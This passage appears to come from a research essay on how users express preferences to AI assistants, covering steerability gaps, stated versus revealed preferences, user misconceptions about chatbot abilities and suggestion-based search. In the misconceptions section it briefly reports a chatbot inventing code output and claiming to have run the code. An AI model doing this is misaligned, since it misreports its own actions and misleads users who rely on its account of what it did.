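The policy does better on average, but the first user can't avoid its effect by insisting, because the assistant treats every claim above 0.8 alike. Under the policy, a user who knows the penalties also can no longer rely on adding them to her true values, because that works only if the assistant takes her statement literally.

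The assistant can avoid the conflict by asking the user whether she wants the funny email or the witty one. The user with a weight of 0.95 picks the funny email, the user with a weight of 0.79 picks the witty one, and the assistant doesn't have to guess what either of them meant. It only needs to suspect that the user may not have considered the witty email, which is a much weaker assumption than that it knows what she had in mind.

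Asking the user questions takes effort, and the assistant influences her answers by choosing what to ask about. Seeing a new option may also change what she wants. If she isn't there to answer, the assistant could follow her words and mention the alternative. For example, if she asked for a funny email, it would write one and add that it can also write a professional email with some wit.

Mentioning what is missing isn't always enough. Cahyono also instructed the models to keep critical information and to say when they had left something out. In the harder condition, unannounced omissions fell to between 2% and 8% of answers, but Gemini still left out a critical point in 58% of its answers, down from 68%. A user can easily ask for a second draft of an email, but if she is about to start a generator, the first answer needs to include the warning.

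## What users know about an assistant's options, and what showing options changes

The email user may not know which emails the assistant can write, and she may fail to get a particular email even if she knows it's possible. Researchers have measured the second difficulty much more directly than the first.

### Asking for something the model can produce

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, compare what a user gets from a generative model with the best result that anyone could conceive of. They split the shortfall into two parts:

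- The producibility gap is the value of the best option in Γ minus the value of the best option in X.
- The steerability gap is the value of the best option in X minus the value of the option that the user gets.

For the user with a humour weight of 0.79, a perfect email that scored 1 on both qualities would be worth 1.403. The best email the assistant can write, the witty one, is worth 1.008, so the producibility gap is 0.395. If she claims a weight of 0.9 and gets the funny email, worth 0.790, the steerability gap is 0.218.

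The steerability gap can be larger than her loss, because it includes value that she could not have obtained with any statement. When the witty email had a penalty of 0.37, she could not get it with any pair of weights. The steerability gap would still be 0.218, of which 0.145 would be a loss from her choice of words and 0.073 would be due to the penalty.

Researchers usually can't measure this gap, because they don't know exactly what a user wants or whether the model could have produced it. Vafa and colleagues got around this by giving people a goal that the model had already produced. They prompted an image model with a random caption and showed the resulting image to a participant, who had five attempts to reproduce it by prompting the same model and saw each result before trying again. Other people judged how close the participant had come. Since the model could produce the goal image,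 any shortfall had to be a steerability gap.

The study covered 10 image models, 554 goal images and 277 participants. Raters found 60% of the reproductions unsatisfactory and were very satisfied with only 10%. Revising the prompt helped a little. Raters judged the fifth image closer to the goal than the first image 62% of the time, when chance would give 50%. This rate ranged from 51% to 74% across the models.

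Some of that improvement was probably luck. Vafa and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rewrite 100 of the participants' first prompts without seeing the goal or any of the images. When GPT-4o had as many rewrites as the participants, its best attempts achieved 52% of the improvement that the participants' best attempts did. With 20 rewrites, they achieved 87%. Much of what looks like learning how to ask may therefore come from having several tries.

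The participants' descriptions weren't always at fault. In 54% of cases, raters thought the first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image it had produced. By the fifth prompt, this had risen to 62%. These participants were in a similar position to the honest email user, whose accurate statement gets her the wrong email. But an image model can also produce different images from the same prompt, so even the original caption might not have reproduced the goal. Letting participants choose the random seed, a number that fixes this random variation, made no significant difference, though they still didn't know which seed had produced the goal.

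Restricting a model's range of outputs can make it easier to steer. When Vafa and colleagues limited one model to a few seeds, participants came closer to their goals, but the model could match fewer of the images people might want. Still, a model with a larger range isn't always harder to steer. Participants steered DALL-E 3 at least as well as the less capable DALL-E 2.

A smaller study tested five language models on 118 news headlines. Each participant saw an original headline and a version that the model had rewritten in a different style, then had five attempts to get the model to reproduce that rewrite from the original. Raters were very satisfied with about 18% of the results. They judged the last attempt closer to the target rewrite than the first attempt 47% of the time, which is no better than chance.

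One participant wanted a mock-academic headline about an actor's artistic development. Her first attempt had the right tone and shared a key phrase with the goal headline. She kept adding instructions, and by the fifth attempt the headline read like an ordinary newspaper profile. The task was harder than a normal request, though, because participants couldn't use words from the goal headline unless the original headline also contained them.

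Every participant in these experiments was looking at an option that the model could produce, so the experiments measure how hard it is to express a goal rather than the effect of being unaware of an option. A user who has never imagined the witty email wouldn't know to ask for it. Users rarely need one exact email, though, so the experiments may overstate how often people end up dissatisfied. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and later ones may follow prompts more closely.

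### Showing choices instead of stating preferences

If people find it hard to describe what they want, an assistant might learn more from their past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with choices between lotteries. Each of their 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them from new but similar pairs. Finally, the participants made their own choices from 13 new pairs.

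Ellis and Huang gave one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 a participant's earlier choices and another copy her written instructions. They counted how often each copy picked the same lottery as the participant. The copies' choices could determine her bonus, so she had a reason to write useful instructions.

| What the agent received | Share of new choices it matched |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
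| Her choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| The instructions she wrote | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |

The written instructions helped the agent about two-thirds as much as the 13 choices did. Just two choices could help as much as the instructions if they came from the more difficult pairs or from pairs designed to reveal inconsistent attitudes to risk. A standard economic model of risk preferences, fitted to the same 13 choices, matched 75%, so the agent seems to have used the choices well.

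The instructions that Claude wrote worked about as well as the choices themselves, so the information in the choices could also be put into words. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, while the participants' own averaged 239. The participants tended to write about the highest prize and the chance of winning it, while Claude wrote more about expected value.

The advantage of choices was small and didn't apply to everyone. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two worked equally well for the rest. Choices had the largest advantage for people whose preferences are hard to summarise in a simple rule. For example, many people prefer a certain prize to a larger but uncertain one, then reverse their preference when the chances of winning both prizes fall by the same proportion. Among participants who showed no such reversals, the two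 agents did about equally well. With each additional reversal, the agent with instructions did 4.1 percentage points worse and the agent with choices did 2.6 points worse.

Participants mostly couldn't tell which method worked better for them. Ellis and Huang had each participant pick one of the two agents to act for her. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Most participants (82%) picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so they chose badly mainly because their expectations were wrong. An email user choosing between describing her preferences and pointing to old emails might choose badly for the same reason.

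The results were similar with GPT-5.4, but lotteries are an unusually simple case. The agent could see both options in every earlier pair, so it couldn't be wrong about what the participant had turned down, and the new pairs resembled the old ones. Past choices would be less informative if the assistant had gained new options since then.

### What people believe an assistant can do

Conversation logs provide some evidence that people misjudge what assistants can do. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, studied logs from a free, text-only chatbot that couldn't open web pages, run code or remember earlier sessions. The researchers used language models to search 11,429 conversations involving Python code for requests that assumed an ability the chatbot lacked, then checked the candidates by hand. They found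 such requests in 450 conversations. Users expected the chatbot to read something online in 221 of these, treated it as a calculator in 85, asked it to run code in 84, and asked for an image or other non-text output in 62.

The chatbot often failed to correct the mistake. Only about a quarter of the conversations about web access or calculation, and 36% of those about running code, included an explicit statement that the chatbot couldn't do something. In one case, a user asked for the result of some code, and the chatbot supplied plausible output and claimed to have run the code.

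Some mistakes may have lasted longer than others because the failures were harder to notice. O'Brien and colleagues identified returning users by IP address. Of those who expected web access, 18% expected it in more than one conversation, but nobody who asked for an image asked for one again in a later conversation. A missing image is obvious, whereas an invented summary of a web page can pass for a real one. However, they note that people whose requests visibly failed may have stopped using the chatbot.

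The 450 conversations are about 4% of the total, but this isn't a reliable estimate of how common such mistakes are. The search may have missed some, and some users may have been testing the chatbot. The logs also end in May 2024, and what counts as a mistake changes as assistants gain abilities. When OpenAI first let GPT-4 run Python code in 2023, for instance, only paying subscribers could turn the feature on, and it later became a default.

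The logs also don't show when people expect too little, because someone who thinks an assistant can't do a task has little reason to ask for it. Expecting too much can cause a loss too, as when the email user states a weight of 0.71 and only two emails exist. But the user in the original example expects too little, and there is less evidence about that case.

In *Behavior Latticing* (2026), people who often used language models rated actions that an AI agent might take for them. One participant said she would find the proposed actions helpful but doubted, from past experience, that the agent could carry them out. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings may have reflected what participants thought agents could do as well as the quality of the proposals. They didn't test whether those doubts were justified.

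Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, offer a theory of why people struggle here. With ordinary software, menus and buttons show what the program can do. With a language model, the user has to imagine a good result and how the model might produce it before she writes anything. Subramonyam and colleagues call the distance between her first intention and a prompt that makes good use of the model the "gulf of envisioning". They divide it into three gaps:

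- The capability gap is not knowing how to turn her goal into a task that the model can do well.
- The instruction gap is not knowing how to word the task.
- The intentionality gap is not having a clear enough idea of the result to judge what comes back.

Someone who writes only "Write a toast for Taylor" may get an acceptable toast and have no way to tell whether the model could have written a better one. The email user is in a similar position, although the theory is based on research into how people write and solve problems, not on an experiment with assistants. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still describes closing this gulf as a core challenge.

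A user's beliefs about the options can also distort the preferences she states. *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions* (Viappiani, Faltings and Pu, 2011) gives the example of a student looking for a home. She wants low rent, no furniture and a journey of less than 10 minutes to the university. After weighing these against each other, she would like home D best.

| Home | Rent (Swiss francs) | Type | Minutes to university | Furnished |
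|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | Room | 17 | Yes |
| B | 500 | Room | 32 | Yes |
| C | 600 | Apartment | 14 | No |
| D | 600 | Studio | 5 | No |
| E | 650 | Apartment | 32 | No |
| F | 700 | Studio | 2 | Yes |
| G | 800 | Apartment | 7 | No |

Suppose a search tool begins by asking what type of home she wants. She doesn't mind, but she believes that apartments are the most likely to be unfurnished, so she asks for an apartment. That belief is true of this list, but her answer steers the tool away from D, the unfurnished studio, and towards C or G. Her belief about the options has led her to state a preference she doesn't have.

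The email example is an illustration, and none of these studies directly tests its mechanism. A direct test would give people the same assistant but different information about what it can produce, then measure whether they ask for something different and end up worse off. In their music experiment, Cen and co-authors changed what people believed about how the algorithm learned, but not which songs they thought it could play. Viappiani and colleagues came closer in an experiment with real housing listings, because they changed which options people saw and measured both what people asked for and what they chose.

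### Comparing the remedies

Suppose again that the user with a true weight of 0.79 knows only about the funny and professional emails, but the assistant can write all four. The table gives the value of the email she ends up with under several remedies. It assumes that she picks her favourite of the drafts she sees and that reading them takes no effort.

| What the assistant or developer does | Value if she claims 0.81 | Value if she claims 0.9 |
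|---|---|---|
| Returns one draft | 0.935 | 0.790 |
| Lets her revise her request after one draft | 0.935 | 0.790 |
| Discloses the penalties on the two emails she knows | 0.935 | 0.790 |
| Returns the two highest-scoring drafts | 1.008 | 0.935 |
| Returns the three highest-scoring drafts | 1.008 | 1.008 |
| Adds the witty email as a suggestion | 1.008 | 1.008 |
| Lists all four emails and their penalties in advance | 1.008 | 1.008 |

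Every remedy that helps the user works by showing her an email she didn't know about. The remedies differ in how much the assistant has to know and how much work they leave for her.

#### Returning several options

Returning several drafts requires the least from the assistant, which only has to show the next few options in its own ranking. The more the user exaggerates, the further down that ranking her favourite may be. If she claims 0.81, the witty email ranks second, so two drafts are enough. If she claims 0.9, the funny email scores 0.70, the middling one 0.64 and the witty one 0.54, so she needs three.

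Viappiani and colleagues analysed this approach for some common ways of combining preferences. If the errors in the tool's model of her preferences are limited, the chance that her favourite is among the top few options doesn't depend on how many options there are. A short list can therefore be useful even with a huge catalogue. But the chance falls quickly as the number of preferences rises, so a short list works best when she has few preferences.

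The options at the top of a ranking can also be too alike. Viappiani and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a cheap portable computer with a long battery life. The best matches may all weigh about three kilograms, so she never learns that lighter ones exist and never says she would like one. Similarly, a user shown five versions of the same joke would not learn what other jokes the assistant could write, or ask for one.

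The user also has to read every draft she is shown. In the example with a prior over two option sets, learning which set the assistant had was worth at most about 0.05 to her, so the effort of comparing extra drafts could easily outweigh the benefit.

#### Suggesting what might win

A suggestion can be more useful than the next item in the ranking if the assistant chooses it to reveal a preference the user hasn't mentioned. Viappiani and colleagues propose the look-ahead principle, which is to suggest options that aren't the best match for the preferences stated so far, but probably would be if the user stated one more.

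If the student has asked only for a low rent, Home A is the best match, and the tool has to choose another home to show her. Home F is the closest to the university, but it is expensive and furnished, so it doesn't show her that she could live nearby without giving up her other wishes. Home E differs from A in every respect, but she could find each of those differences in one cheaper home or another. Home D is a better suggestion because it would become a serious candidate if she wanted a studio, an unfurnished home or a shorter journey.

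To put a number on this, Viappiani and colleagues assume a 50% chance that she has an unstated preference about each of the three remaining features. If she does have one, they estimate how likely it is to favour D over all the cheaper homes. Their estimates are 50% for type, 20% for distance and 50% for furniture. The chance that at least one unstated preference would make D a serious candidate is then

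1 − (1 − 0.25) × (1 − 0.10) × (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.49.

The figure is 0.45 for home C and 0.125 or less for every other home she hasn't seen, so the tool would suggest D first.

Forty people, mostly undergraduates, tested the method by searching real listings for student housing. One version of the tool showed the six best matches, and the other showed three matches and three suggestions. Each participant used both versions, then read all 100 listings and named their true favourite.

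| Order in which students used the tools | Found their favourite with the first tool | Found their favourite with the second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Matches only, then with suggestions | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then matches only | 72% | 67% |

The rise from 45% to 80% could partly reflect practice, but the students who began with suggestions didn't improve on their second search. On the first search, 72% of them found their favourite, compared with 45% of those who began without suggestions. Each group had only about 20 students, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

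Students also stated more preferences with suggestions (5.8 on average, compared with 4.8 without) and needed about four rounds of searching instead of about six. Among students who missed their favourite the first time, 83% of those who then stated more preferences found it on the second search, compared with 45% of the others. The experiment doesn't show why suggestions had these effects. A suggested home might correct a student's belief about what is available, or just remind her of something she cares about.

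Vafa and colleagues found a similar advantage for images. In an experiment with 500 people, some participants revised their prompts as before. Others wrote one prompt, then repeatedly saw two variations of the current image and could keep that image or switch to one of the variations. The table shows how much closer the last image was to the goal than the first was, according to a computer measure designed to reflect human judgments of similarity.

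| Method | Gain for general images | Gain for abstract tile patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 0.053 |
| Choosing among tuned variations | 0.053 | 0.072 |

For the tuned variations, Vafa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to decide how different the suggestions should be in each round. These variations produced more than twice the improvement that people made by rewriting prompts. Random variations also helped, but less. The participants could still see their goal, so the experiment shows that recognising a step in the right direction is easier than describing one. It doesn't show whether variations would lead people to an image they had never considered. The only model tested was Stable Diffusion 1.4, from 2022.

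Suggestions require more from the assistant than a list of drafts does. The housing tool had a complete catalogue and a fixed list of features, and it treated each preference as being about a single feature. Emails have no fixed list of features, so an assistant may leave out a quality that matters to the user.

Whoever chooses the suggestions also gains some influence over the user. The students who began without suggestions chose homes with an average rent of 587 francs. After they saw suggestions, the average rose to 613. Viappiani and colleagues take this as a sign that the students had found homes they liked more. But a website that earned more from expensive homes might suggest them for that reason, much as a biased agent chooses which options to reveal.

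#### Revising after a draft

Most assistants already let the user ask for changes, and she doesn't have to imagine the finished email beforehand. But she has to see a reason to ask, and the user who claims 0.9 sees none because she gets the email she expected.

Drafts can also narrow her search. Subramonyam and colleagues review evidence that people become attached to early ideas and so explore fewer alternatives. They suggest that someone with only a vague goal may be especially likely to settle on the first draft and make small improvements to it. The user who claims 0.81 does something similar: she gets the middling email, adjusts her request and never finds the witty one. Planning more carefully before the first request could help, but it takes effort, and she can plan only for emails she can imagine.

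Revision works better if the assistant remembers earlier comments. Viappiani and colleagues give the example of a tool that only looks for a home that is similar to the current one and fixes the latest complaint. The student sees home A and says she wants it unfurnished, so the tool shows C. She asks for a shorter journey and gets G. She says G is too expensive, and the tool goes back to C. She can repeat this cycle forever without seeing D. A tool that combined her comments would reach D as soon as she mentioned the journey.

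#### Disclosing defaults

A developer could instead tell users in advance what the assistant can do and which options it tends to favor. This could help with every later request, not just one, as a suggestion does. O'Brien and colleagues argue that tools should communicate their abilities outside the conversation, because the chatbot in their logs often gave a false impression of what it could do. But a few examples may not be enough. Subramonyam and colleagues found that the sample tasks on ChatGPT's opening page were often too general to help people plan a request.

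The developer also has to disclose what the user doesn't already know. Telling the email user that the funny email has a penalty of 0.2 doesn't help her, because she already knows that. Telling her that the assistant avoids humour in professional emails is more useful, even without a number, because it implies that the assistant can write funny ones.

Some defaults matter even though few users would think to ask about them. Ellis and Huang found that when a participant's instructions and past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. A user who provides both would need to know this to judge how much weight the assistant will give her instructions.

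None of these studies measured whether disclosing defaults improves people's requests. Users would have to read the disclosure before writing a request, when they may not yet know which default will matter. The developer would also have to revise it whenever an update changed the assistant's behaviour.
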